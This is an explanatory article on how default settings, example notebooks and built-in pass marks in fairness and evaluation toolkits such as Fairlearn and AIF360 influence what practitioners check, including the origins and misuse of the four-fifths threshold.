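# How default settings in packaged evaluation toolkits shape what practitioners check

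## What is a default in an evaluation toolkit, and why might it matter?

An evaluation toolkit is a software package that supplies ready-made tests, metrics, charts or reports for assessing an AI system. Practitioners, meaning people who build, test or approve AI systems as part of their job, use toolkits because writing every test from scratch is slow and requires specialist knowledge. Whoever writes the toolkit must decide many things in advance, such as which metrics to include, how to compute them and what to plot. A default is what the toolkit does, shows or offers when the user makes no choice.

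Toolkits fall into three broad families. Fairness toolkits compare how a model treats different groups of people. Two of the best known are Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft Research and is now a community project, and IBM's AI Fairness 360 (AIF360). In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) counted more than 71 bias metrics in AIF360. Explanation toolkits try to show why a model made a particular prediction. SHAP, a Python package, scores how much each input contributed to one prediction. It computes these scores, called feature attributions, from Shapley values, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. InterpretML, an open-source package from Microsoft, includes several explanation methods.

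The newest family of toolkits tests language models for safety. These toolkits, also called harnesses, send a model test prompts, collect its answers and score them, often using another language model, called a judge. Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute, is an example.

### Four kinds of default

Programmers usually reserve the word "default" for a preset value in the code. Users of a toolkit meet at least three other kinds.

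- A preset parameter value: when a user asks Fairlearn for the gap in selection rates (the share of each group that receives the favourable decision, such as being shortlisted), the function compares the highest group with the lowest unless the user changes a parameter called `method`.
- The example notebook that users copy: a notebook mixes runnable code with explanation, and most of the eleven practitioners whom Deng and colleagues observed pasted code straight from notebooks or documentation.
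- The menu of supported tasks and metrics: according to Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, the selection-rate function works only for classification, so a team whose model predicts a quantity, such as an exam mark, gets no ready-made figure from it.
- The chart or summary shown first: Fairlearn once came with a dashboard that two of the eleven practitioners valued for quick scans, and a quick scan covers whatever the dashboard happens to plot.

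These differ in how easily a user can notice and undo them. A parameter, such as Inspect's choice of judge, has a name and an entry in the documentation, and a user can override it with one word of code. A missing metric doesn't appear in the user's code, and to make up for it the user has to write the metric or find another package. Developers may have good reasons for offering a narrow set of metrics. IBM advises practitioners to use AIF360 only for allocation or risk-assessment problems with well-defined protected attributes, such as sex or race, but a user who never reads that advice sees only what the package can do.

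### Why people keep defaults

Defaults are common outside AI. Columbia Business School gives the example of clicking "next" during a quick software installation. Psychologists have proposed three reasons why people keep defaults.

People tend to keep defaults partly because changing them takes effort. Switching the setting may be quick, but the user first has to learn that an alternative exists and then work out which option to prefer, which is the harder step in a fairness analysis. People also tend to treat defaults as advice, assuming that whoever set the option had a reason, and they probably assume this more readily when the package comes from a large research laboratory. Finally, a default becomes the reference point for judging the alternatives, so moving away from it feels like giving something up, and losses generally weigh more heavily than equal gains.

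The most famous evidence comes from organ donation. In 2003 Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be donors. Some read that they had just moved to a state where people are donors only if they sign up (opt-in), and 42% agreed to donate. Others read that everybody there is a donor unless they decline (opt-out), and 82% remained donors. Either group could change the answer with a single mouse click, so physical effort can explain little of the difference. Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries. Between 4% and 28% of people had consented to donate in the opt-in countries, compared with 86% to nearly 100% in the opt-out countries.

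A third group in their online experiment had to choose without a default, and 79% chose to donate. The opt-out figure was nearly the same, so the opt-out default moved very few people, and nearly all of the effect came from the opt-in default. A default steers people to the extent that it differs from what they would otherwise have chosen. Many users of a fairness toolkit presumably have no settled view on, say, how to summarise a gap across three groups, so the default can influence them more.

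Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, pooled 58 comparisons of opt-out and opt-in defaults, with 73,675 participants. The opt-out default had an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations (d = 0.68, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), which is medium-sized by the usual convention. When the outcome was yes or no, the opt-out default raised uptake by about 27 percentage points on average.

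Effects varied very widely around that average. Of the 58 comparisons, 46 showed a significant positive effect, ten showed no significant effect, and two showed a significant effect in the wrong direction. Sampling error accounts for only about 2% of the variation. Defaults worked better for consumer purchases and seemingly worse for environmental choices, but such factors left most of the variation unexplained. A designer therefore cannot use the average to predict how a particular default will perform.

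Jachimowicz and colleagues also tried to find out which of the three reasons matter. Two raters scored how strongly each study's design would trigger each reason. Effects were larger where the default looked like a recommendation or the status quo, although the status quo result fell short of significance in a robustness check. Effort made no detectable difference, but this is weak evidence against it because the studies hardly varied how difficult it was to switch. Governments do vary this difficulty. Chile, for example, once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box and later required a notarised statement.

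Decision speed may explain some of the spread. White et al. (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, noted that many studies had found null or negative effects and asked whether speed made a difference. Their four experiments, pooled with four pilots, showed a clear advantage for the default when people decided quickly and a trivial one or none when they took longer. Practitioners are often in a hurry. In the survey that Deng and colleagues ran alongside their interviews, 14 of the 24 people who answered the question said they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness issue. The parallel is loose, though, because answering quickly in an experiment differs from working to a deadline.

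### The dispute over publication bias

Defaults are one type of nudge, which is a change in how somebody presents a choice that leaves every option open. Stephanie Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 effect sizes from 212 publications on nudges and reported an average of d = 0.43. Researchers and journals publish positive results more readily than null ones, which inflates averages like this. Two teams challenged the evidence by reanalysing the data with corrections for this bias. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, estimated an average of 0.04. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, used three correction methods and got −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08.

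It is less clear how far this weakens the case for defaults. Mertens and colleagues sorted nudges into types, and *How well do nudges work*, a summary of their work, gives defaults as the example of the "decision structure" type. Maier and colleagues estimated a corrected average effect of 0.12 for that type, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.43, and judged the evidence inconclusive. Szaszi and colleagues, who include Goldstein of the organ-donation study, explicitly exempted defaults from their sceptical conclusion.

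The exemption cites only the 2019 meta-analysis, so it depends heavily on how well that work handled publication bias. Jachimowicz and colleagues used trim-and-fill, which estimates how many studies are missing from a literature and adds them back. It added eight studies and raised the average effect from 0.68 to 0.80, which suggests that the missing studies had large effects. When Szaszi and colleagues used the same method on the general nudge data, it cut the average from 0.43 to 0.08. This is some reason to think that the default studies are less affected by publication bias than the rest, but not a strong one, because such checks become unreliable when studies differ as much as these do.

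Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) argues that the near-zero averages follow from an assumption that true effects are spread symmetrically around their mean. Since 91% of the observed effects are positive, a symmetric model centred near zero implies that many negative results went unpublished. Alternatively, most nudges may help a little and a few may help a lot, and the data alone cannot show which explanation is right. The blog Data Colada also objected that studies this different should not be averaged, and Maier's team replied in Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*. In *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) also reached a null result after correcting for publication bias.

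The evidence for defaults seems stronger than for most nudges, though the size of their effect is uncertain. A larger gap is that these studies mostly concern people choosing a pension, a product or their donor status, and a professional setting up a test may behave differently. The studies make it plausible that toolkits steer their users, but showing that this happens requires evidence about toolkits.

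### Sensitivity and persistence

A default steers users only if changing it changes the result (sensitivity) and users leave it in place (persistence). These are separate claims, and both need testing. Keeping a default does no harm if the setting doesn't affect the result, and a setting that strongly affects the result steers nobody if all users choose their own value.

People can keep a default without it having much effect on the outcome that matters. Nearly everyone in opt-out countries stays on the organ donor register, but Johnson and Goldstein estimated that an opt-out default went with a much more modest rise in actual donations, from 14.1 to 16.4 donors per million people. Consent does not always lead to donation, because relatives can object and hospitals may lack the means to carry out transplants. Later studies conflict on whether donations rise at all. A press release from the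 German science news service idw describes a study of five countries that switched to opt-out (Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales) in which donation rates did not increase. Schulze Spuentrup (2023) compared countries that switched, including Argentina and Wales, with countries that kept opt-in, and found a marked and lasting increase.

With software, sensitivity is the easier claim to check, because anyone can rerun the same test with a different setting. The worked example in Fairlearn's guide has 18 people in three groups, with selection rates of 0.75, 0.50 and 0.50. The default method subtracts the lowest rate from the highest and returns 0.25. Fairlearn's alternative takes the largest difference between any group's rate and the overall rate, here 10 out of 18, and returns 0.19. For the same predictions, a team that tolerates gaps of up to 0.20 would reject the model under the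 default and accept it under the alternative.

Persistence is harder to establish because it requires evidence about what people do. Brain imaging is one field with such evidence. Software for analysing brain scans first picks out the small volumes of brain that show enough activity to pass a cut-off, called the primary threshold, and then groups them into clusters. Woo, Krishnan and Wager (2014), in *Cluster-extent based thresholding in fMRI analyses*, surveyed papers from 2010 and 2011 and could determine this threshold in 484 of them. The software package FSL had a lenient default of p < .01, which 65% of the 69 papers using FSL reported. Another package, SPM, had a stricter default of p < .001, and only 7% of the 298 papers using it reported p < .01.

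In simulations by Woo and colleagues, the lenient threshold produced at least one false cluster in 9% to 12% of brain maps, although the procedure is supposed to keep that figure to 5%.

Woo and colleagues concluded that the software's default was the largest influence on the threshold researchers used. A survey cannot quite prove this, because laboratories that wanted a lenient threshold may have chosen FSL for that reason, which would produce the same pattern. A difference as large as 65% against 7% is hard to explain by such choices alone, but only an experiment that randomly assigned packages to researchers could rule out that explanation.

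## Do fairness toolkits change what practitioners check?

Several teams have interviewed practitioners as they used fairness toolkits, and one has counted the fairness functions that developers call in public code. This work shows reasonably well what people check when they use a toolkit, but it is much harder to tell whether they would have checked something different with another toolkit, or with none.

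### Recasting a problem to fit the tool

Deng and colleagues asked their 11 practitioners to think aloud as they used Fairlearn and AIF360 to help decide which students should receive extra tutoring. This let the researchers hear the reasons for the practitioners' choices. They also surveyed 56 people online to see whether the same patterns held more widely.

Practitioners can treat the tutoring problem as regression, which predicts a quantity such as each student's exam mark, or as classification, which predicts a category such as pass or fail. Seven of the 11 practitioners framed the task as regression, but five of those seven then recast it as classification because the toolkits supported classification better. One practitioner copied the classifier from the example notebook.

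Recasting the problem can change what a fairness check can find. Suppose students need 50 marks to pass and a third of each of two groups will fail. The failing students will score about 45 in one group and about 20 in the other. A pass/fail model puts them all in the same category. If the college offers tutoring to everyone in that category, or draws lots because places are short, the two groups have the same selection rate. A metric that compares selection rates will show no gap, although the failing students in one group need far more help. A team that predicted marks would at least have the difference in its data.

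These five cases are probably the most direct evidence that a fairness toolkit can influence practitioners' choices. The practitioners had already settled on one approach and abandoned it for a reason related to the tool, so the evidence doesn't depend on comparing them with other people, who might have worked differently anyway.

Still, they are only five people, and Deng and colleagues had asked them to use the toolkits. With only an hour or so for the interview, they had good reason to choose an approach that the software supported. At work they might work around the toolkits' limits, though some survey respondents wanted the fastest available solution, which suggests that many practitioners would not. It is also not clear that classification is the wrong choice here, since the college must eventually decide whether to offer each student tutoring.

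### Before and after a toolkit tutorial

Everyone in the tutoring exercise had a toolkit, so it could not show what practitioners check without one. In *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) came closer to showing this by observing some people before and after they learned to use a toolkit. They interviewed 30 practitioners, of whom 11 had already used Fairlearn, nine had used AIF360, and ten had no practical experience of measuring fairness.

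The ten novices each spent about two hours on the exercise. They first investigated whether a hospital could predict which patients would be readmitted within 30 days. An interviewer then gave five of them a tutorial on Fairlearn and the other five a tutorial on AIF360, using a dataset on credit defaults. Finally, they investigated whether an insurance company could predict which people would make heavy use of medical services. The 20 experienced practitioners did only the hospital task, with the toolkit they knew best already loaded. Participants could describe a step instead of coding it, and the interviewers had code ready for the likely steps.

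Balayn and colleagues planted problems in both datasets. In the hospital data, for example, they made region correlate closely with race, so that a model could infer race even if a practitioner deleted the race column. In the insurance data, most of the missing body weights belonged to women, so dropping incomplete records would mostly remove women.

Before the tutorial, the novices did not readily think about fairness. Afterwards they discussed whether their model's outputs might be unfair, compared fairness metrics with one another and with accuracy, and began suggesting remedies. Balayn and colleagues conclude that toolkits raise awareness of fairness and make it easier to address. One participant could imagine running a quick check, finding something unexpected and looking further.

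It is unclear how much of this change came from the software. The tutorial explained algorithmic fairness as well as how to use the package, and the interviewers had already asked participants to explain their choices throughout the hospital task. When an interviewer asked one novice whether the toolkit had changed their perspective on harms, the novice credited the discussion more than the toolkit. The study had no third group that heard the same explanation without seeing a toolkit, which would have helped separate the software's effect from the explanation's. The study does show that practitioners pay more attention to fairness after somebody introduces them to it through a toolkit.

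### Taking the toolkit at face value

Balayn and colleagues were less encouraged by how people used the metrics. Six of the ten novices took the toolkits at face value, as did four of the nine participants with more experience and two of the eleven with the most. They applied every available metric without considering whether it suited the problem, or declared a model satisfactory once certain metrics, often picked arbitrarily, reached certain values.

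The pattern suggests that experience makes people more critical, but the sample is too small to be sure. If experience made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one between 6 of 10 and 2 of 11 would still appear about 8% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples). The most experienced participants had also chosen to keep working on fairness, so they may have been more critical from the start.

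In the supplement to their study, Balayn and colleagues sorted the 30 participants by how they chose their metrics and placed 11 under "all available metrics". One of them planned to check all of Fairlearn's group fairness metrics because fairness matters in a hospital. Another would start with statistical parity, which compares selection rates, and then "probably go down the list". For people who work like this, the metrics that developers include in a toolkit largely determine which ones get checked.

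Some practitioners who run every metric also think about which ones matter. Four of the 11 also gave another reason for favouring particular metrics, such as weighing up which kind of error would do more damage or consulting experts and the law. Computing everything and then deciding what matters is a defensible way to begin, but deciding is difficult because metrics can conflict. One participant pointed out that improving a model on one kind of fairness can make it worse on another. A practitioner can't tell from a long list of results which one to act on.

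Lee and Singh (2021), in *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits*, compared six toolkits and consulted practitioners through a focus group, an interview and a survey. Among other gaps, they found limited guidance on choosing a metric. They also describe a tension between giving users too much information and simplifying too far. For practitioners who go down a toolkit's list of metrics, a shorter list would be easier to understand, but it would also give more influence to whoever shortened it.

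### Harms that the metrics do not cover

A common worry is that fairness toolkits narrow people's attention to what the metrics measure. Many possible harms fall outside those metrics. The insurer in the second task might use the predictions to set prices, which could be objectionable even if the model's errors fall evenly across groups. Marital status might be an improper basis for predicting hospital readmission. Balayn and colleagues also asked about harms from producing the system, such as the energy used in training and the working conditions of data labelers.

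They found no evidence that toolkits made practitioners consider these wider harms more or less. This counts against the strongest version of the worry, that learning about a toolkit makes people forget harms they would otherwise have raised. The evidence is weak, though, because novices tended to think of few harms in the first place and so had little to forget. A narrowing effect could also take months of routine use to develop, and a two-hour interview would miss it.

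Practitioners with more experience of fairness were more worried than these results would suggest. Of this group, 55% expressed concerns, including that toolkits might limit critical thinking or encourage people to look for technical fixes to social problems. One said that many companies treat fairness as a small checkbox. These practitioners have seen toolkits in use, but their concerns are still opinions about what others do.

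### Training, employers and the choice of toolkit

Balayn and colleagues found no notable difference in how users of Fairlearn and AIF360 thought about harms, at any level of experience. If toolkits steer their users, people with different toolkits should behave differently. Participants did notice differences between the two toolkits. They often described Fairlearn as having fewer metrics and methods, and one praised AIF360 for covering individual fairness, which means that similar people get similar results. When a toolkit lacked a function, practitioners seemed to use another method, and some mentioned having to design their own. Deng and colleagues, in earlier work, also did not report major differences between users of the two packages.

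This is the best evidence against the idea that a toolkit's particular defaults matter much, but it has two weaknesses. The interviews included so few users of each toolkit that they could only have picked up a large difference. Both toolkits also mainly compare groups, and participants described both as suited mostly to data in tables, so comparing them cannot reveal the influence of choices they share. One of those choices seems to be the better support for classification that led five people to recast the tutoring problem. Balayn and colleagues warn that the differences could matter more for beginners who learn about fairness only through a toolkit.

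How people had learned about fairness seemed to make a larger difference. Half of the participants who had learned about the metrics mainly through code looked at all of them without reflecting on what they meant, as did 70% of the novices who had only been introduced to them briefly in the interview. All ten participants who had talked more with researchers (seven) or worked in interdisciplinary teams (three) judged their choices by the use case. Courses did not reliably help. The four participants who had taken machine learning ethics courses that introduced toolkits raised no harms in the interview. Another participant, who had been trained through worked cases, identified several.

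General experience mattered too. Three of the practitioners who were new to fairness thought to evaluate their model separately for different parts of the population, though they couldn't name a fairness metric that does this. Some people evidently check for unequal treatment because they are good at their jobs, and a toolkit may do little more for them than make the check faster.

Employers limit what fairness toolkits can achieve. Participants told Balayn and colleagues that their organisations often set no requirements about harm and that responsibility for it was unclear. Some had to build tools or run training in their own time. Participants also often said that whoever had commissioned a model had the final say on deploying it, so a practitioner could report a problem but not stop the launch. In such a firm, a better default might change only what practitioners report.

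The toolkit still matters, but the influence of its defaults probably depends on the user's training and time, because people with little of either are the most likely to accept whatever the software offers. The interviews are consistent with this, since novices took the toolkits at face value most often, but the samples are too small to test it. Balayn and colleagues acknowledge this limit and call for follow-up quantitative studies.

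### What developers call in public code

Unlike interviews, published code shows what practitioners do when no researcher is watching. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (Das, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) searched GitHub, the largest site for sharing open-source software, for projects that mention any of 13 fairness packages, including Fairlearn and AIF360. The search found 1,885 candidates in March 2025, and 204 remained after the removal of false matches, such as projects that imported a package without using it.

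About 71% of the 204 projects were for learning or exploration, such as tutorials and trial runs. This makes the example notebook more important, because learners may well get their first idea of a fairness check from it.

The other 60 projects addressed what Das and colleagues call real-world problems, such as credit approval, fraud detection and keeping patients in clinical care. They sorted the measurement functions used in these projects into five types. Group metrics compare how a model treats whole groups, and individual metrics compare how it treats similar people. Subgroup metrics look within groups or at combinations of attributes, such as race and sex together, and a fourth type covers both groups and individuals. Utility metrics are supporting functions, such as counts of false positives, that a developer can build on.

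| Type of metric | Share of the 60 real-world projects |
|---|---|
| Utility | 83% |
| Group | 17% |
| Individual | None |
| Subgroup | None |
| Group and individual combined | None |

The 83% is based on which functions people called, and what they did with the results is often unclear. A developer who uses a utility function to count false positives separately for men and women, and then compares the counts, is checking group fairness. Another developer might call a utility function for something unrelated to fairness. In one project that Das and colleagues describe, the call to one of the packages only converted comments into another format.

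None of the 60 projects called functions for subgroup or individual fairness, although both were available. GerryFair, one of the 13 packages, exists to check subgroups, and AIF360 includes metrics for individual fairness. So including a metric in a package is not enough to get developers to use it. Das and colleagues suggest that these metrics may be too complex, or that developers lack supporting tools and guidance on their practical benefits. Prominence could be another reason, if documentation and examples present group metrics first, but the code cannot show why a developer did not use a function.

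This seems to conflict with the behavior of the 11 interview participants who used every metric available. The two findings are compatible if "available" means the metrics a person has just seen in a tutorial or on a documentation page, which are far fewer than the package contains. If so, the notebook influences what practitioners check more than the full list of metrics does. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

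Even a call to a well-known group metric doesn't guarantee a meaningful check. One project that Das and colleagues describe examines whether London's Metropolitan Police showed ethnic bias in using force. Its code calls AIF360's disparate impact metric, which divides one group's selection rate by another's, so equal rates give 1. The code then subtracts 0.5 and takes the absolute value. The result is 0 when one group's rate is half the other's and 0.5 when the rates are equal, so a reader who took 0 to mean "no bias" would mistake a twofold difference for equal rates. A study that only counted function calls would still record this project as checking group fairness.

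The police project's name looks like a university module code, which suggests that some of the 60 "real-world" projects are coursework. Das and colleagues also left out real-world projects with only one contributor, and they had no access to the private code that companies deploy. Their figures describe open-source practice, and a bank's internal checks may be quite different.

The team also analysed 4,212 issue reports and comments from the packages' GitHub pages. About a fifth asked for opinions, often about which fairness problems to look for or which metric to use in a given situation. Some of these came from the packages' developers, who were debating what to build. Even so, we would expect this much uncertainty if many users had no settled preference that a default would have to override.

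### Is the toolkit the cause?

Practitioners who use fairness toolkits tend to believe that the toolkits affect their decisions. Richardson and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Fairness in Practice*, asked 20 practitioners to make critical decisions with fairness toolkits in a simulated scenario. From surveys and interviews, they concluded that the toolkits were "incredibly impactful" on decisions, although the way the toolkits presented results needed much improvement. This supports the general claim that people act on what a toolkit shows them, but it doesn't show that another toolkit, or another setting in the same one, would have changed their decisions, and participants may not be good judges of that.

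The two main interview studies observed 41 people between them, on tasks the researchers had invented, and nobody's job or customers depended on the outcome. Invented tasks are useful because everyone faces the same problem and the researchers know what is wrong with the data. But they also remove the colleagues, deadlines and domain experts who might correct a poor choice or force one. Most importantly, neither team randomly assigned people to different defaults. Both studies can show how people behave with these toolkits, and the recasting of the tutoring problem gives a plausible account of how a toolkit changes somebody's mind, but neither study can measure the size of the effect.

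Researchers could run a more convincing test with fairly few resources. They could give every participant the same package, dataset and instructions, and change only the example notebook, so that half see one that compares selection rates and half see one that compares error rates. If participants' final reports used the same metrics as their notebooks, the notebook would be the cause. Repeating the test with experienced practitioners would show whether training protects against the effect.

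The closest evidence so far is a user study of 54 students by Johnson, Bartola and colleagues, reported in *Fairkit-learn*. It compared three packages: scikit-learn, a general machine learning package with no fairness metrics; AIF360; and the team's own toolkit, fairkit-learn. Each came with a notebook containing a tutorial and tasks. Students using fairkit-learn produced models with a better balance between fairness and quality than students using either of the others. The team says its users can select models up to 67% fairer and 10% more accurate than those they would be likely to train with scikit-learn, though these figures are a best case.

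Students chose worse models with AIF360 than with fairkit-learn. Fairkit-learn is built on AIF360 and supports all of its metrics, so a shortage of metrics in AIF360 cannot explain the difference. Fairkit-learn adds an automatic search that can evaluate thousands of models. It then shows the user a small set of the best trade-offs, leaving out any model that another beats on both fairness and quality. AIF360 leaves that search to the user. The most likely explanation is that students chose better models with fairkit-learn because the software had found and displayed them.

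The study provides some evidence that what a toolkit does and shows by default affects the result, even when the same metrics are available. However, the participants were students, and the team was evaluating its own product. The packages also differed in several ways, including their tutorials, so the study cannot isolate the effect of any single default. It also measured which models people ended up with rather than what they thought to check.

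## What happens when the toolkit supplies the fairness metric and the pass mark?

Some fairness toolkits supply both a metric and a pass mark, the value at which a result counts as acceptable. A user who runs the default check therefore gets a verdict along with the number. The most common pass mark, 0.8, comes from US employment regulation, where officials used it to decide which employers to look at more closely. Some toolkits present it as the test of whether a model is fair.

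### Two metrics, one shortlist

The 0.8 figure usually applies to the disparate impact metric, the ratio of two groups' selection rates:

disparate impact = P(selected | group B) ÷ P(selected | group A)

The vertical bar means "given", so the top half is the probability that a person gets selected given that they belong to group B.

Another common metric, equal opportunity, considers only the people who deserve to be selected. It requires the model to find the same share of them in each group:

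P(selected | qualified, group A) = P(selected | qualified, group B)

This share is the true positive rate. Computing it requires knowing who was qualified, whereas the disparate impact metric needs only a record of who was selected.

If a model shortlists 50 of 100 job applicants from group A and 39 of 100 from group B, the disparate impact metric is 0.39 ÷ 0.50 = 0.78, which is below the pass mark of 0.8. The same decisions pass if the metric compares rejection rates instead, because the model rejects 50% of group A and 61% of group B, and 0.50 ÷ 0.61 = 0.82.

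Watkins and Chen (2024) point out in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* that legal scholars noticed this inconsistency in the 1970s. In hiring, the convention of counting selections resolves it. In other fields, it may be unclear which outcome is favourable. For example, being flagged for a follow-up visit could be a benefit to one patient and a nuisance to another.

The ratio also doesn't account for sample size. At these selection rates, it is 0.78 whether each group has 100 applicants or 1,000. With 100 per group, a model with no tendency to favour either group would still produce a gap of 11 percentage points or more about 12% of the time (by a two-proportion z-test), so most researchers would not call the gap statistically significant. With 1,000 per group, such a model would produce a gap that large less than once in a million times.

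Small employers face an extreme version of this problem. In *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, Raghavan and Kim describe a firm that hires three of ten men and two of ten women. The ratio of the women's hiring rate to the men's is 0.67, which clearly fails the four-fifths rule. If the firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the same test would have shown a disadvantage to men.

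The result also depends on how selective the employer is. In another of Raghavan and Kim's examples, an employer hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants. The ratio is 0.75, which fails, although the gap is only half a percentage point. A second employer hires 90% and 73%, and passes with a ratio of 0.81 despite a gap of 17 points. (Comparing rejection rates would reverse this second result, since 10% ÷ 27% is 0.37.) It is hard to say which employer is treating people worse without knowing more about the jobs, but the pass mark gives a definite result for each.

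Equal opportunity can disagree with both versions of the ratio. Suppose that 60 people in group A and 45 in group B were qualified, and that everyone on the earlier shortlist of 50 from group A and 39 from group B was among them. The true positive rates are then 50 ÷ 60 = 0.83 for group A and 39 ÷ 45 = 0.87 for group B. Equal opportunity nearly holds, and the small difference favours group B, which is at a disadvantage on the disparate impact metric.

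Equal opportunity takes qualifications into account, so it depends on somebody's judgment of who is qualified. Suppose the employer relied on ratings from past managers who underrated people from group B, and 60 of the group's applicants were really qualified. The model found only 39 of those 60, a true positive rate of 0.65. A toolkit using the managers' ratings would still report 0.87 and show no problem, while the disparate impact metric would still be 0.78. Raghavan and Kim count it as one of the main strengths of comparing selection rates that biased records of who did well cannot distort the comparison.

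So which of these metrics a toolkit shows first may determine whether a team thinks it has a problem. The choice between them depends on how much the team trusts its data about who was qualified, and the toolkit's developers cannot know that in advance.

### How a compromise became a pass mark

Watkins and Chen traced the 0.8 figure to guidelines that California's Fair Employment Practice Commission issued in 1972, but found no official explanation for the number. The best account is anecdotal and comes from a later handbook on employment testing. The drafters wanted a statistical test as the first step, but enforcement staff had no practical way to run one. One camp also favoured a cut-off of 70% and another 90%, so they settled on 80%.

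In 1974 the federal office that oversaw government contractors adopted the figure in a memo as a trigger for further scrutiny. In 1978 four federal bodies included it in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which cover hiring tests and other ways of choosing staff. Under these guidelines, the agencies would generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it was below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, and generally not if it was higher.

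Officials needed a quick way to sort cases because the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the federal law against job discrimination, faced up to 80,000 investigations a year by one estimate. The agencies described the threshold as a rule of thumb, "not intended as a legal definition". They also said that a smaller gap could count if it was statistically and practically significant, and that a larger one might not count if it rested on very few people.

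A legal finding of disparate impact requires much more than a ratio. The plaintiff must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative that would have caused less disparity. The four-fifths figure bears only on the first step, and even there courts usually give more weight to tests of statistical significance. Raghavan and Kim conclude that a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact.

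In 2015 the computer scientist Michael Feldman and colleagues proposed turning the rule of thumb into a definition, under which a dataset "has disparate impact" if the ratio of selection rates is 0.8 or less. Watkins and Chen point out that the rule had guided officials on which employment cases to look into, whereas the definition states what counts as disparate impact in any yes-or-no decision.

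The comparison group also changed. The 1978 guidelines compare each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate, while the 2015 definition compares it with the majority group's rate. If group B in the earlier example were the majority, the 2015 formula would give 0.50 ÷ 0.39 = 1.28, and the shortlist would pass. It would still fail under the guidelines, because group B's rate is 78% of group A's. Some toolkits avoid this problem by accepting only ratios between 0.8 and 1.25, so the result is the same whichever group's rate is the numerator.

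The 2015 definition also moved the boundary slightly. If the model had shortlisted 40 people from group B, the ratio would be exactly 0.80. That passes under the guidelines, which refer to rates *below* four-fifths, but fails under the 2015 definition.

Feldman and colleagues said they had fixed the value at 0.8 for notational convenience, and did not present it as a general truth about fairness. Watkins and Chen acknowledge this, and also accept that it is hard to show that the 2015 paper caused toolkit developers to adopt the figure, since the developers could have taken it straight from the guidelines.

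### What the toolkits do with 0.8

Watkins and Chen surveyed seven fairness packages, including three commercial products and Audit-AI, a package from the hiring-assessment company pymetrics. Six of the seven suggested a threshold of 0.8. The comparison dates from February 2022, and developers may have revised the documentation since.

| Package | How it presented 0.8 in early 2022 |
|---|---|
| Aequitas | Gave a "pass" to ratios between 0.8 and 1.25, for several different metrics |
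| Audit-AI | Described 0.8 as a legal requirement and passed models above it |
| AIF360 | Marked the threshold in its interactive demo and gave an equivalent range in a notebook |
| H2O.ai | Flagged ratios outside 0.8 to 1.25 in tutorials |
| Salesforce Einstein | Showed the threshold in a demo, under the name "Disparate Impact" |
| FairPlay's Mortgage Fairness Monitor | Sorted results into bands: below 80%, 80% to 90%, and above 90% |
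| Fairlearn | Suggested no threshold and called the metric a selection rate ratio |

A "pass" label steers users more than a line on a chart does, because they no longer have to decide for themselves what the result means. Audit-AI's developers also added a legal claim that the agencies behind the threshold had rejected in writing decades earlier.

Several of the packages also used the figure outside hiring. AIF360's notebook is about medical spending. FairPlay sells to mortgage lenders, yet the federal fair-lending rules that Watkins and Chen checked do not mention a four-fifths test for disparate impact. The developers of Aequitas applied the range to other metrics, such as the false positive rate, which is the share of true negatives that a model wrongly labels positive. Rates of 1% and 1.3% for two groups would then fail, with a ratio of 1.3, while rates of 40% and 48% would pass, with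 a ratio of 1.2. The compromise in California does not justify judging errors this way, though there may be other reasons to do so.

Developers sometimes knew about the problem. A paper describing H2O.ai's workflow says it is unclear whether the threshold is relevant to other fairness measures, but few people who copy code from a tutorial will have read the paper.

Watkins and Chen count more than 600,000 downloads across the four open-source packages and treat this as a sign of how far misleading legal claims could spread. The total overstates the problem because about 58% of the downloads are of Fairlearn, which they praise for leaving the threshold out. Downloads are also a poor guide to the number of users, since automated systems often install the same package repeatedly.

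The survey shows that the default existed, but not how many people kept it. Watkins and Chen found one suggestive case, in which a data scientist working with Fairlearn looked for a recommended threshold, couldn't find one, then turned to AIF360 and used 0.8. One case proves little, but it is consistent with the interviews in which some practitioners declared a model satisfactory once certain metrics reached certain values. People who want a pass mark may borrow one from another package, in which case a developer who leaves it out has less influence than a rival who includes it.

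### When a screen becomes a target

Officials and courts apply the four-fifths figure to decisions an employer has already made about real applicants. Developers often apply it before anyone has used the model. Raghavan and Kim argue that this changes what the figure measures, because developers now build the model to satisfy it.

They explain the change through the instruction given to a learning algorithm. Normally the instruction is to find the model that predicts the data most accurately. With a fairness constraint, it is to find the most accurate model whose ratio is at least 0.8. Many toolkits also include a "disparate impact remover", a method from the 2015 paper that alters the data to bring the groups closer together. Raghavan and Kim describe a more manual process in commercial practice, in which a firm builds a model, runs the tests, removes inputs that contribute to a gap, and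 repeats this until the model passes.

An employer can pass without treating anyone better. The employer with the shortlist of 50 and 39 could drop two people from group A, which would raise the ratio to 0.81 (39 ÷ 48) without helping anyone in group B. A firm could also add well-qualified people from group B to its test data, which would raise that group's measured selection rate without changing the model. If the test involves statistical significance, the firm could use a smaller dataset, where real gaps are harder to detect. A model that selected people at random would also pass, though it would be useless for hiring.

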